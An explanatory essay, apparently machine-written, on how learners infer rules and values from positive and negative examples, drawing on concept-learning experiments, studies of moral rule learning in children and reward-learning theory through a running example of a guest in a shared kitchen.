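For each of the six attributes, a hypothesis that fits the first day either requires that day's value or ignores the attribute, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. The second day shows that humidity doesn't matter, which leaves 32.

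The third day is an ordinary negative example. It differs from the first two in sky, temperature and forecast, and any of these could be why Aldo didn't enjoy it. It therefore rules out only the four hypotheses that ignore all three. The fourth day rules out another 22, leaving the boundaries that Mitchell (1997) gives for this example.

If the third day had been rainy but otherwise identical to the second, the "no" would have removed 16 of the 32 hypotheses, because only the sky could have explained it. In general, if a negative example differs from the positive ones in *d* attributes that might matter, it rules out a fraction 1/2^*d* of the hypotheses. The fraction is a half for one difference, an eighth for three, and less than a thousandth for ten.

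The order matters too, at least at the beginning. If the learner had heard about the rainy day before any positive example, 909 of the 973 hypotheses would have survived. A "yes" on the first day left only 64. A "yes" rules out far more hypotheses than a "no" here because the average hypothesis covers only about six of the 96 possible days. In the kitchen with ten unrelated foods, the two answers ruled out equally many.

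In more complicated domains, a learner may need positive examples even to learn from a negative one. *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* (VanLehn, 1989) describes Sierra, a program that learned procedures from examples. When a broad hypothesis wrongly covered a negative example, Sierra added conditions to it from the narrowest hypothesis, which came from the positive examples. Sierra typically had between 30 and 150 conditions to choose from, and processing a few negative examples could take it 30 hours before VanLehn found a faster method.

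*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, on artint.info, points out that a single mislabelled example can ruin the method, because the learner permanently discards every hypothesis that the example contradicts. This weakness matters for a guest as well as a machine.

### Experiments on positive and negative examples

Psychologists were comparing positive and negative examples long before Winston. In 1933 Kenneth Smoke found that people who saw both kinds learned concepts about geometric figures no faster than people who saw only positive examples. Carl Hovland pointed out in 1952 that this might be because negative examples often carry less information, rather than because people are worse at learning from them.

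A kitchen can illustrate Hovland's point. Suppose foods differ in four ways: labelled or not, opened or not, sweet or savoury, and on the top or bottom shelf. A guest knows that exactly two of these features decide what is allowed, which gives 24 possible rules. The true rule is that guests may eat food that is unlabelled and already open.

Two positive examples can be enough for a guest to work out that they may have food that is open and unlabelled. If the guest may have an open, unlabelled jar of jam from the top shelf and an open, unlabelled block of cheese from the bottom one, the two foods share only the features that matter. With negative examples alone, the guest needs at least five. Two must be unlabelled but unopened, to show that neither taste nor shelf can make up for being unopened. Another two must be open but labelled, to show the same about being labelled, and one must be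 both labelled and unopened.

In 1953 Hovland and Walter Weiss took this into account by giving people sets of examples that contained enough information to identify the concept, whether the examples were positive or negative. People still did better with positive ones. So besides carrying less information, negative examples also seem to be harder to combine, perhaps because people have to keep track of what each one rules out.

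People make much better use of a "no" when they can choose what to ask about. In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin used 81 cards that varied in four ways, with three possible values for each. They showed people one card that fit the concept and let them ask about others. One good strategy, called "conservative focusing", was to ask about cards that differed from the first in only one feature. A "no" meant that the feature mattered, and a "yes" meant that it didn't. People who did this created their own near misses, and they needed only four questions to learn which of the four features mattered.

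Contrast also helps young children. Lawson, Sipone and Harris (2023), in *Accentuate the negative*, cite a 2013 study in which three-year-olds had to work out which of several objects was a "wug one". They did better after seeing one object that was a wug and one that wasn't than after seeing two that were.

### When a helpful speaker chooses the example

In all the cases so far, a negative example narrows the learner's hypothesis or leaves it unchanged, but it can also make people generalise *more* widely. In *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015) told 175 students that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain, and asked how likely it was that Nirvana's music does too. Across this and similar questions on other topics, such as fruit and ships, the students gave an average probability of 35%. When they also learned that a more distant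 item, such as the sound of a falling rock, lacked the property, the average rose to 54%.

This is odd if a negative example can only rule things out. The sound of falling rocks isn't much like Nirvana's music, but its lack of a property is hardly a reason to think that Nirvana's music has it. The inference makes more sense if the listener considers why the speaker mentioned a falling rock. A speaker who knew that only classical music had the effect could have said "but Metallica's music doesn't", which would have been much more useful. The choice of a rock suggests that the boundary lies between music and other sounds.

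In a simplified example, a listener learns that Mozart's music has some property, and thinks it equally likely that the property belongs to classical music only, to all music, or to all sounds. The probability that Nirvana's music has it is then 2/3.

1. The fact about the rock rules out "all sounds". If it came up by chance, the other two hypotheses are still equally likely, and the probability for Nirvana falls to 1/2.
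2. Now let the fact come from a speaker who could have mentioned either the rock or Metallica, and who chooses a remark in proportion to how strongly it would lead the listener to the truth. If only classical music has the property, the remark about Metallica would make the listener certain of this, while the one about the rock would leave the probability at 1/2. The speaker therefore chooses the rock only one time in three.
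3. If all music has the property, the speaker can only choose the rock. Hearing about the rock is therefore three times as likely under "all music" as under "classical music only", and the probability for Nirvana rises to 3/4.

Voorspoels and colleagues compared this kind of model with a simpler one, in which the speaker picks at random from the things that lack the property. The simpler model applies the size principle to negative examples and also shifts belief towards the broadest hypothesis that survives, but the shift was too small to match what people did.

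Their third experiment tested the explanation directly, with 200 people online. Some were told that participants in an earlier study had chosen the negative fact because they thought it would be helpful. The others picked one of 49 face-down cards and were told that each card listed a random fact, although they all saw the same fact. The negative example again made the first group generalise more widely, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, but it made almost no difference (0.07) in the group that picked cards.

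The two groups also saw different practice questions, which the researchers had chosen to make each story believable, so the story about the cards may not account for the whole difference. Still, the groups drew different conclusions from the same negative facts.

Children respond to the speaker's intentions from an early age. Lawson and colleagues told 98 children between three and five that, for example, hawks have "omat bones" and donkeys do not, and asked whether seagulls have them. Some heard that the experimenter had picked the pictures "to help me teach you some things about these animals", and the others that she had grabbed them from a box without looking. The children extended the property to the new animal 70% of the time when she had chosen the pictures deliberately, compared with 52% when she hadn't. When both example animals had omat bones, her intentions made no reliable difference.

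The three- and four-year-olds did this only when they heard an explicit "not". When the experimenter said that donkeys have "ulnar bones", which implies that they don't have omat bones, only the five-year-olds treated it as a contrast. Reformulations also leave the "not" unstated, which may partly explain why young children learn so little from them.

### Knowing only that two cases differ

A learner shown a near miss finds out that two similar cases have different labels, and which one is positive. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, studied what a learner could do knowing only that the labels differ. In their version of Gold's game, the learner sees an endless sequence of pairs. One case in each pair belongs to the concept and the other doesn't, but the learner isn't told which. Every case that belongs to the concept eventually appears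 in some pair.

Winston's program could not have learned what an arch is without being told which structures were arches. If the teacher had shown it one structure with the top block in place and another with the block on the ground, and said only that one of them was an arch, the program could have worked out that support matters, but not whether an arch must have it or must lack it.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the learner can't succeed without the missing information. There are two hypotheses with no cases in common. In the kitchen, these might be that guests may eat only what is in the left cupboard, or only what is in the right one. A housemate holds up one item from each and says "you can have one of these, but not the other". Even if the cupboards held endless food and the housemate went through all of it this way, the guest would still not know which cupboard to use.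 No food would be safe to eat either, since none is allowed under both hypotheses. A single positive example, such as "you can have the rice", would settle which cupboard is allowed.

In their other example, everything is allowed except one item, which the learner has to identify. Here the missing information does little harm, and the pairs have an advantage over positive examples. Every pair must include the forbidden item, because it is the only one that differs from the rest. If the first pair is cake and rice, the guest can already eat anything else in the kitchen. If the second is cake and bread, the cake must be the forbidden item.

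Correct positive examples would also be enough here, since the guest could keep going down a fixed list and guessing the first item nobody had yet allowed. But this fails if the housemates might make even one mistake, because they could allow every item in the kitchen, and the guest couldn't tell which permission was the mistake.

Pairs make mistakes easier to spot. Suppose the guest hears about cake and rice, cake and bread, rice and lentils, cake and eggs, and cake and lentils. Cake is missing from one pair, rice and lentils are each missing from three, and bread and eggs are each missing from four. The guest guesses the item missing from the fewest pairs, which here is cake. If the housemates make only finitely many mistakes, the forbidden item will be missing from only finitely many pairs, while the number of pairs missing any other item will grow without limit. The method works even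 if the guest doesn't know how many mistakes to expect.

Most concepts are not like this. Li and colleagues prove that if there are no mistakes, a learner can identify a class of concepts from pairs only if positive examples would also be enough. They leave out concepts that contain everything or nothing, since these have no pairs. Any two hypotheses must also overlap and together include every case, unless one lies inside the other.

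That condition is hard to meet in a kitchen. "Guests may eat anything sweet" and "guests may eat anything on the bottom shelf" overlap, but neither includes savoury food on the top shelf. A housemate could always pair a sweet food from the bottom shelf with a savoury one from the top, or a sweet food from the top with a savoury one from the bottom. Every such pair fits both hypotheses, so the guest would never find out which was true. For ordinary hypotheses like these, the guest needs to know which of the two foods is acceptable.

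### The cake before and after the party

On Friday a housemate tells the guest not to touch the birthday cake in the fridge. On Saturday the house has its party. On Sunday morning about half the cake is back in the fridge, and the same housemate says "do have some cake".

This pair of examples is close to a near miss. The cake is as sweet as it was on Friday, contains as much milk, still has no label and is on the same shelf. If any of these had made it off limits, it would still be off limits. The pair also rules out all 1,024 ways to divide ten foods into allowed and forbidden, because each gives the cake the same status on both days.

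A guest who considered only what a food is and where it is kept would conclude that the housemates had contradicted themselves. Likewise, a version-space learner that described foods only by these features would find that no hypothesis fit all the examples. Winston's program could learn from a block on the ground because it already recognised support. Similarly, the guest can learn from the cake only if they can notice the party and see that it could matter.

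Even then, the party is only one of four differences. By Sunday somebody has also cut the cake, it is the weekend, and the housemates have known the guest for longer. Any of 15 combinations of these differences could explain the change. Further examples can rule out some of them. If another party is cancelled on a Tuesday, and Ben offers the guest some of the uncut cake, then neither the cutting nor the weekend was necessary.

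The guest might still learn only a rule about parties. To get from there to the value, they need contrasts that involve other food. Ben's two eggs become available when he decides to go out for breakfast, and Ana's yoghurt does when her early shift is cancelled. Winston's program handled the wedge by finding a small category that included both wedges and bricks. In the same way, the guest can look for what a party, a breakfast and an early shift have in common, which is that somebody had planned around the food. This works if the guest already has the idea of someone counting on something. Contrasts can show the guest that this idea is the relevant one, but they may not be able to supply it. (Researchers who test AI models use similar contrasts, in which a harmless request closely resembles a harmful one.)

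The guest also learns nothing from the cake unless certain things are true of the housemates. In his lecture, Winston called conditions like these "felicity conditions". The student has to trust that the teacher is telling the truth, and the teacher has to know what the student already understands. A housemate who forgets that the guest was away on Saturday and didn't hear about the party will not realise how arbitrary Sunday's offer looks to the guest. The guest must also assume that the housemates are applying the same value on both days. If they have instead grown fond of the guest and relaxed the rules, the guest should conclude that everything in the fridge is now available, including Ben's eggs.

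Even if Ana offers the cake on Sunday only because it is going stale, and not to teach the guest anything, the two remarks still refute every hypothesis that depends on the food alone. But her intentions affect how far the guest should generalise. If she says on Friday "not the cake until after the party", the guest can reason like the listeners who heard about the falling rock. If guests were forbidden to eat any of the housemates' food, Ana could have said so, and she would have had no reason to mention the party.

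To choose a good contrast deliberately, Ana has to know which difference matters, and people often can't explain their own sense of what is acceptable. But a shared house produces many contrasts without anyone designing them, because plans change and food becomes available. The housemates just have to mention these changes. If they speak up only to forbid things, they won't mention the cake on Sunday, and the guest may let it go to waste.

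## How people learn moral rules from prohibitions and permissions

No household or legal code can mention every possible act, so anyone learning a set of rules has to assume something about the acts that no rule covers. For example, housemates might give a guest rules about the yoghurt, the cake and the eggs but say nothing about the lentils, the washing machine or the garden chairs.

### Closure principles

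A closure principle settles the status of every act that the stated rules don't cover. Under natural liberty, whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, give the example of a child whose parent says "You can't play in the living room". A child who applies natural liberty will infer that every other room is fine. Another closure principle, residual prohibition, forbids whatever is not permitted. If the parent had said "You can play in the living room", a child who applies this principle would infer that every other room is off limits.

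Neither principle follows from the rules themselves. A guest who has heard "not the yoghurt" and "not the cake" and applies natural liberty assumes that no other food is forbidden. Under residual prohibition, the same guest would eat nothing, because nobody has permitted any food yet.

### The rules of mice

When no rule they have learned covers an action, people do not seem to always apply the same closure principle. *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) found in several experiments that participants who learned only prohibitions inferred that anything not expressly forbidden was allowed (natural liberty), while those who learned only permissions inferred that anything not expressly allowed was forbidden (residual prohibition).

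Stegall and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 adults online. Participants read about a farm with four barns (red, blue, yellow and green), where an older mouse teaches the others the Rules of Mice. The rule book has only two rules, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. Half of the participants read that mice are allowed to visit these barns, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible, obligatory and forbidden it was for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn. Another 40 adults did the same after reading that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns.

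| Rule for the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible? | Green barn forbidden? | Green barn obligatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

No rule mentioned the green barn, but its average permissibility rating was 5.74 after two prohibitions and 1.93 after two permissions, a difference of nearly four points on a scale that spans five points.

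Nichols and Gaus had predicted this from the idea that people expect a teacher to know the rules and choose the most informative examples. Suppose a kitchen has 100 foods, and the guest thinks the house is equally likely to forbid three of them or 97. If Ana wants to explain the rules in as few words as possible, she will list the three forbidden foods in the lenient house and the three permitted ones in the strict house. The guest might therefore conclude from a single "not the yoghurt" that the house is lenient.

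The same words can also be evidence that the house is strict. Suppose Ana volunteers nothing, and the guest picks a food at random and asks about it. The chance of hearing "no" is 97% in the strict house and 3% in the lenient one, so a "no" raises the odds that the house is strict by a factor of about 32. Whether a prohibition suggests that other foods are allowed therefore depends on whether Ana is summarizing the rules or answering a question about a randomly chosen food.

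The mouse experiment tested learning from a summary, since participants knew that an older mouse taught the rules and that there were only two. A child who hears "don't touch that" during an ordinary afternoon doesn't have this information. The results are good evidence that adults draw a sensible conclusion from a short, complete list of rules, but they don't show that people do the same with scattered corrections.

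Nichols and Gaus also found that participants who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to infer liberty, so people may lean that way when the form of the rules doesn't favor either inference. Participants were less inclined to infer liberty when the new act was potentially harmful. This is reasonable, because a teacher may leave out a warning they think nobody needs, as Ana might with the antibiotics in the fridge door. But a guest who leaves the antibiotics alone does so because they know what antibiotics are for, which a list of forbidden foods could not have taught them.

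### What people must do

Neither prohibitions nor permissions led adults to think that Marky had to visit the green barn. Both averages in the last column were well below the midpoint of 3.5. This agrees with the logic of the three concepts, because if Marky must go somewhere, he may go there, but being allowed to go doesn't mean he must. Similarly, a guest who knew which foods in the kitchen they could and couldn't eat would still not know whether guests are supposed to help with the cooking.

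The rating was somewhat higher after prohibitions (2.36) than after permissions (1.34), and Stegall and colleagues leave the reason open. Perhaps a few participants thought that if two barns were closed to Marky, he had to go to one of the others.

After reading about obligations, adults leaned towards thinking that Marky could go where he liked once he had done his duty. Their average rating of how forbidden the green barn was fell reliably below the midpoint, but their average rating of how permissible it was, 4.02, was not reliably above it. The permissibility ratings had a standard deviation of 2.27, close to the largest possible for that average on a six-point scale. Most people must therefore have answered near one end or the other, which means they disagreed about what follows from a list of duties.

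Children drew a different conclusion. The researchers told a simpler version of the story to 103 children aged four to six, out of a planned 120, using "okay" and "have to" instead of the formal terms. After hearing about two barns that were not okay, 25 of 35 children said the green barn was okay. After hearing about two that were okay, 23 of 34 said the green barn was not, a result just short of statistical significance. But 23 of the 33 children who heard that mice *have to* go into two barns also said the green one was not okay.

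Age mattered only when the children heard prohibitions. Older children were much more likely than younger ones to infer liberty from them, whereas even the four-year-olds seem to have inferred residual prohibition from permissions. The youngest children may therefore tend to treat an act as forbidden unless somebody has said otherwise. Stegall and colleagues mention earlier findings that young children enforce rules strictly and confuse what someone ought to do with what they can do. They also suggest that adults from cultures with stricter norms than the United States might answer more like the children.

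If this is right, a small child who hears mostly "no" could become more cautious than the parents intend. But the evidence for this tendency is thin, because it comes from about 35 children per group and a single story about barns.

### The poverty of the moral stimulus

People seem to know several things about moral rules without being taught, including closure principles. Lopez (2018) describes the best-known case in *Learning Moral Rules*. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think a bystander may pull a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. Most also think the bystander may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one and save five.

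These judgements fit the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The man on the footbridge is used to stop the trolley, whereas the harm to the person on the sidetrack is a side effect, since the plan would work just as well if the track were empty.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, uses cases like this to argue that children are born with a capacity specific to morality. The argument, as Lopez presents it, has the same shape as the argument for innate grammar:

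1. People's judgements follow the doctrine, so they must keep track of ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery (touching someone harmfully without consent).
2. It is implausible that instruction or ordinary learning made them sensitive to anything so abstract.
3. The better explanation is an innate moral faculty, which lets children acquire such rules from little evidence.

In *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Mikhail says people acquire a "moral grammar", an intricate set of rules and ideas that they apply mostly without awareness. In *Is Morality Innate*, Prinz (2007) traces the idea of a "moral acquisition device", modelled on Chomsky's language acquisition device, to the philosopher Susan Dwyer and to Mikhail. Prinz is sceptical of the idea and suspects it appeals partly because it makes humans look nobler.

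The argument depends mostly on its second step, a claim about what children hear and how well they can learn from it. Even if that claim is true, it shows only that something restricts the rules children consider, and the restriction need not be specific to morality. The argument from Gold's theorem had the same gap.

Researchers who call moral psychology innate often accept that moral rules are learned. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, describes an influential model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich. In this model, evolution supplied the mechanisms for detecting, storing and enforcing rules, and the local culture supplies most of the rules. They note that all known cultures have norms and that children pick them up early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!" Heyes argues instead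 that people inherit only general-purpose learning processes, and that children build the parts specific to norms by talking and interacting with others. She complains that the two sides rarely test their theories against each other.

### Rules against doing and rules against allowing

The philosopher Shaun Nichols has developed the most detailed reply to the argument, starting with a simpler distinction than double effect. An act-based rule forbids producing an outcome but not allowing it to happen, while a consequence-based rule forbids both. "Don't steal" is act-based because it doesn't require anyone to prevent theft. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that children could learn to read rules as act-based through the size principle, which favours the smallest hypothesis that contains the examples.

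Suppose the guest hears complaints about four people who broke a house rule about wasting food. All four threw food away, such as a loaf of bread or some milk. The rule might forbid only throwing food away, or it might also forbid leaving food to spoil. If half of all violations of the broader rule involve leaving food to spoil, the chance that all four complaints would be about throwing food away is 1 in 16. Under the narrower rule, all four complaints would certainly be about throwing food away. The complaints therefore favour the narrower rule by 16 to 1.

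*Learning social rules* (2016), a commentary on the paper, describes how the researchers gave people examples of someone breaking a rule and then asked about new cases. Participants who saw only examples of people causing an outcome applied the rule to other acts with similar outcomes, but not to failures to prevent such outcomes. They extended the rule to those failures only when the examples included some.

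*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that one example of a person deliberately causing the outcome was enough to produce this pattern. Participants learned faster than the size principle alone would predict, at least if acts and failures to act are about equally common. In the kitchen example, one complaint would favour the narrower rule by only 2 to 1, so participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw any examples.

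Ayars and Nichols acknowledge that this expectation could be innate, but propose that people form it from the rules they have already learned, most of which are act-based. They tested this by teaching people several rules in a row. Participants who first learned three rules against allowing something were more likely than those who first learned three act-based rules to think that a new rule also forbade allowing its outcome. Learning three rules against allowing something also had more influence than learning one. In a final study, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

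So a few minutes of evidence can shift adults' expectations about what rules are like. Years of evidence could plausibly have created those expectations, although an innate bias that experience can adjust is also possible. *Rational rules* (Nichols, 2021) combines these proposals into a general theory of moral learning, which also covers how people come to believe in natural liberty.

The same reasoning might explain part of double effect. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of a pupil who makes a classmate cry, either on purpose, to create a diversion, or as a foreseen side effect of setting off the fire alarm. The outcomes people intend are a subset of those they foresee, so if every violation a child hears about was intended, the size principle favours a rule against causing the harm on purpose over one that also covers side effects.

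### Objections to the statistical account

The calculation about wasted food assumes that the complaints are a random sample of violations. They may not be, because people are more likely to notice someone tipping a pan of soup into the bin than milk turning sour. If the housemates complain only about what they see people do, all four complaints would concern throwing food away under either rule, and the guest would learn nothing about whether leaving food to spoil is wrong.

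This matters for children because parents mostly react to what a child is doing. A toddler who hits her brother hears "don't hit". She is rarely in a position to stop someone else from hitting him, and few parents would scold her for failing to. The lack of such scoldings is therefore weak evidence that allowing harm is acceptable. Lopez offers better evidence. A parent may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share his own. The child does both things himself and can compare the reactions, so the difference doesn't depend on which violations happen to come up.

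Mikhail makes three criticisms of Nichols's theory. The first is that Nichols takes for granted the concepts the child needs, such as agent, intention, cause and wrong, along with the list of possible rules and the statistical method for choosing among them. The second is that Nichols shows only how children *might* learn moral rules, which few nativists deny. Nativists argue that such learning is improbable given how children develop. The third is that Nichols's examples are far too simple. Ordinary moral knowledge includes exceptions for self-defence, duress, provocation and honest mistakes, as well as a duty to rescue and a prohibition on taking unreasonable risks. Mikhail finds nothing in the theory that explains how a child could learn such complex rules from examples.

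Suppose a child hears dozens of complaints about hitting, none of which concerns self-defence. The size principle would favour "no hitting except in self-defence" over "no hitting", but only if the child already has the narrower rule in mind. Nichols explains well how learners choose between two rules they can already think of, but he says much less about how they come to think of the right one.

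But Mikhail's criticism doesn't show that the missing concepts are specific to morality. A child also needs the ideas of agent, intention and cause to understand why her brother is looking under the sofa. Only "wrong" is clearly a moral idea, and even that word has non-moral uses, such as putting a shoe on the wrong foot.

May raises the different problem that people often wrong each other by failing to do something, such as repay a debt, wash the dishes or remember a birthday. This doesn't refute Nichols, because learners can acquire broader rules if they hear about such cases, but May thinks a theory of moral learning should explain them as fully as it explains wrongful acts. Omissions also qualify the finding that people don't infer obligations from prohibitions. Logically, "you must wash up" means the same as "you must not leave the washing-up undone", so prohibitions could in principle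 teach every duty. But a learner who assumes that prohibitions only cover acts won't learn duties this way unless somebody complains about an omission.

*Learning social rules* objects that learners who only copy the scope of their examples would treat moral rules as arbitrary. People can also ask what a rule is for, extend it to other cases where it would serve the same purpose, and close its loopholes. A guest who did this would see that leaving a loaf to go mouldy wastes it as much as throwing it in the bin. On this view, reading an unfamiliar rule narrowly is a reasonable way to start learning it, but learners should go on to consider its purpose.

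### What small children hear

How much evidence children get about moral rules depends partly on what happens at home. For *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016), observers filmed 26 families in the western United States during two-and-a-half-hour visits when the child was 14, 19 and 24 months old. They logged every time the mother tried to stop what the child was doing or said something negative about it, which happened 10.3 times an hour.

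Most of these occasions had little to do with morality. In 56% of them the child was causing inconvenience, for example by spilling food, and in 38% the child was at some risk, for example from climbing on the furniture. Only 6%, or one every hour and a half, involved harming someone else, usually a parent or a sibling and sometimes a pet. Disputes over property, which come closest to the guest's situation, were rarer still, at 3% of a slightly larger total, or about one every three hours.

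A toddler who treated every "no" as the same kind of rule would therefore learn mainly about mess. But the mothers did not react to everything in the same way. They were firmest about harm to others:

| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commands that were direct ("Don't hit your brother") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Occasions on which the mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
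| Occasions on which she compromised or gave in | 3% | 7% | 10% |

Coders rated how badly someone could have been hurt, and the danger to the child was greater on average than the harm to others. Dahl suggests that mothers still insist more when a child harms others partly because a stair gate can't prevent hitting. Hitting someone, unlike falling off a sofa, also doesn't hurt the child, who must rely on other people to find out that anything is wrong.

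Mothers gave a reason on 41% of occasions, and about equally often for each kind of misbehaviour. When they explained why the child shouldn't harm someone, 63% of their explanations mentioned the harm, as in "That'll hurt your sister". When the child was at risk, 44% mentioned the danger to the child. If mothers also gave reasons 41% of the time when a child hurt someone, they said what was wrong with it on about a quarter of those occasions.

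Children can learn more from the reasons given for prohibitions than from a list of forbidden acts. A child who hears "that'll hurt your sister" after hitting, and again after biting, has been told what the two acts have in common. By the age of three or four, Dahl notes, children think that the rule against harming others has a different justification from rules about mess or custom, and that people can't abolish it by agreement. Children who have heard different reasons for different rules might well conclude this without an innate moral grammar, although they would still need to understand what hurting is.

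Already in their second year, the children were more likely to stop immediately when they were harming someone (59% of the time) than when they were in danger (42%) or making a mess (46%). They might have sensed which rules their mothers cared about most, but it may also be easier to stop hitting than to climb down from an interesting piece of furniture.

The families were not typical of families worldwide, since more than three-quarters of the parents had a college degree. The study was also too small to compare individual children. Observers logged misbehaviour only when a mother reacted, so the figures don't show how often it passed without comment. Without knowing that, one can't say what a child should conclude from a parent's silence.

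### Praise, commands and conversation

Dahl's observers also did not count praise. When mothers commented on behaviour in Demetras and colleagues' recordings, they most often said "good". This gives the child a positive example, but a vague one, because the child has to work out which part of what they did was good.

Parents also tell children what to do. In *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, Bailey watched 15 mothers with firstborn children just over a year old and found that they gave a command about every two minutes. That is about 30 commands an hour, three times the rate of interventions that Dahl recorded, though the two studies observed different families and counted different things. Most of the commands were prescriptions rather than prohibitions. Many presumably had no moral content, and "come here" doesn't imply that standing somewhere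 else is wrong. Still, these children were not learning how to behave only from prohibitions.

Slightly older children also talk about right and wrong. Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008), in *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, searched transcripts of two children between two and a half and five for words like "good", "wrong" and "mean". They found 1,333 conversations on moral matters. The children usually took an active part, and one of their main contributions was giving or asking for reasons. A child who can ask "why?" after a prohibition has an advantage over Gold's learner, which can only receive examples.

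These conversations were mostly about other people's character and behaviour. This partly answers the worry about sampling, because the children heard examples that didn't depend on their own misdeeds. The examples could include failures to help, which a parent would seldom have occasion to interrupt. However, the two children differed considerably, and two are too few to show what is typical.

Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, used software to find moral language in about a million utterances by English-speaking children aged one to six and their caregivers. Words about care and harm were by far the most frequent, and appeared earlier than words about authority, loyalty or purity. They include positive words, like "help" and "rescue", as well as negative ones, like "hurt". A computer model could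 also use this speech to predict people's moral judgements of situations that the conversations did not cover. This suggests that everyday talk contains moral information beyond the specific acts it mentions, but it doesn't show that children use that information as the model does.

Explicit statements can also be very effective. In experiments by Rottman and colleagues (2017), children who heard various kinds of morally relevant testimony about unfamiliar, seemingly harmless acts quickly came to see the acts as wrong, and the effect lasted. The children had not done these things themselves, so they were learning from warnings, which children don't get about grammar.

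If children can learn from a few remarks that a harmless act is wrong, then direct negative evidence passes on the speaker's mistaken moral judgments as easily as correct ones. May makes a related point about Nichols's theory, in which the evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation. A child might learn perfectly from such evidence and still learn a rule that no one should follow.

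### Moral and grammatical feedback compared

Small children probably get much more direct negative evidence about harming others than about grammar. Mothers seldom correct grammar explicitly, but when a child hits someone and the mother reacts, she usually gives a direct command, often holds the child back, and sometimes explains. These reactions are clear enough that the child can suspect she disapproves without seeing them repeated dozens of times.

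Parents also often say "no" early enough to prevent the act. Mothers in Dahl's study first intervened before the child completed a forbidden act on about two-thirds of the occasions involving harm to others, and on at least 90% of the remaining occasions. A parent can see a child reaching for the cat's tail, but can't anticipate a grammatical error like "mouses".

Grammar has the advantage in other respects. Errors such as missing articles can be more frequent, and an adult who responds to one often supplies the correct form, whereas "Don't hit your brother" leaves out how to get the toy back. The child also hears correct sentences all day, but good conduct can be hard to recognise because it may involve no visible action, as when a brother leaves someone else's biscuit alone.

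Direct negative evidence is also more common for acts that are visible and quickly cause harm than for breaches of trust, which a parent may discover only days later, or omissions, which offer no particular moment to interrupt. Learning exceptions to moral rules may depend on indirect evidence. For example, people learn that white lies are acceptable partly because, as May observes, nobody gets punished for them.

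A housemate who sees the guest reach for Ben's eggs can say "not those" before the guest takes them. If the guest finishes the milk and doesn't replace it, the housemates may not notice until breakfast, and by then they may not know whom to correct.

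## What a value contains beyond a list of right and wrong acts

If the housemates caught every mistake, including the milk, and approved of everything the guest did right, the guest could sort every food in the kitchen correctly. But the guest might still not know which allowed foods to choose, what risks to take, or what to do about food nobody has brought home before.

### Ranking the acceptable options

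Suppose a guest may eat the fruit and the rice but not the birthday cake. A reward function can represent this by giving allowed foods positive scores and forbidden foods negative ones. Scores of 2 for fruit, 1 for rice and −1 for cake fit these labels, but so do scores of 1, 2 and −1. A guest choosing between fruit and rice will take the fruit under the first set of scores and the rice under the second. More positive examples won't show which set is right, because "yes, the rice is fine" is true under both.

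If a housemate says "take the fruit instead of the rice", perhaps because the fruit is about to go off, only (2, 1, −1) fits. But the guest has to understand this as a comparison, because if they take it as a prohibition, they will give rice a negative score and stop eating it.

The number of rankings that fit a single sorting grows quickly with the number of items. If a kitchen has ten foods, six allowed and four forbidden, there are 720 ways to rank the allowed foods and 24 ways to rank the forbidden ones. A complete and correct sorting therefore fits 17,280 different rankings.

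Labeling more specific acts could capture part of the housemates' ranking. For example, they could forbid "eating rice when there is ripe fruit." This could take many labels, since ten foods can appear in 1,023 different combinations. Even then, the labels wouldn't show a preference between two acceptable acts, as when the housemates would prefer the guest to eat the fruit but don't want to forbid the rice.

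### Weighing one outcome against another

A guest who knows the whole ranking may still not know how much better one option is than another. Imagine that the guest is late for a train and can grab either a bowl of rice or one of two identical sealed boxes. One box contains fruit and the other contains a slice of the forbidden cake. Scores of (2, 1, −1) and (5, 1, −1) rank the three foods in the same order, but the average scores differ:

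- With (2, 1, −1), a box is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5, so the rice, at 1, is better.
- With (5, 1, −1), a box is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2, so the box is better.

The two choices are equally good when fruit scores exactly 3. To find out whether the housemates score fruit above or below 3, the guest needs to know how they would choose between the rice and the box, or something equivalent.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner still can't determine from several kinds of data, even with an unlimited amount. Error-free comparisons may reveal only the order of the options. Choices between gambles also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores. A person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't, because in a standard model people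 pick the worse option more often when the scores are close. In the simplest form of this model, someone with scores of (2, 1, −1) would choose fruit over rice about 73% of the time, and someone with (5, 1, −1) about 98% of the time. A learner can infer from these frequencies how far apart the scores are, but only if people's mistakes really follow this pattern.

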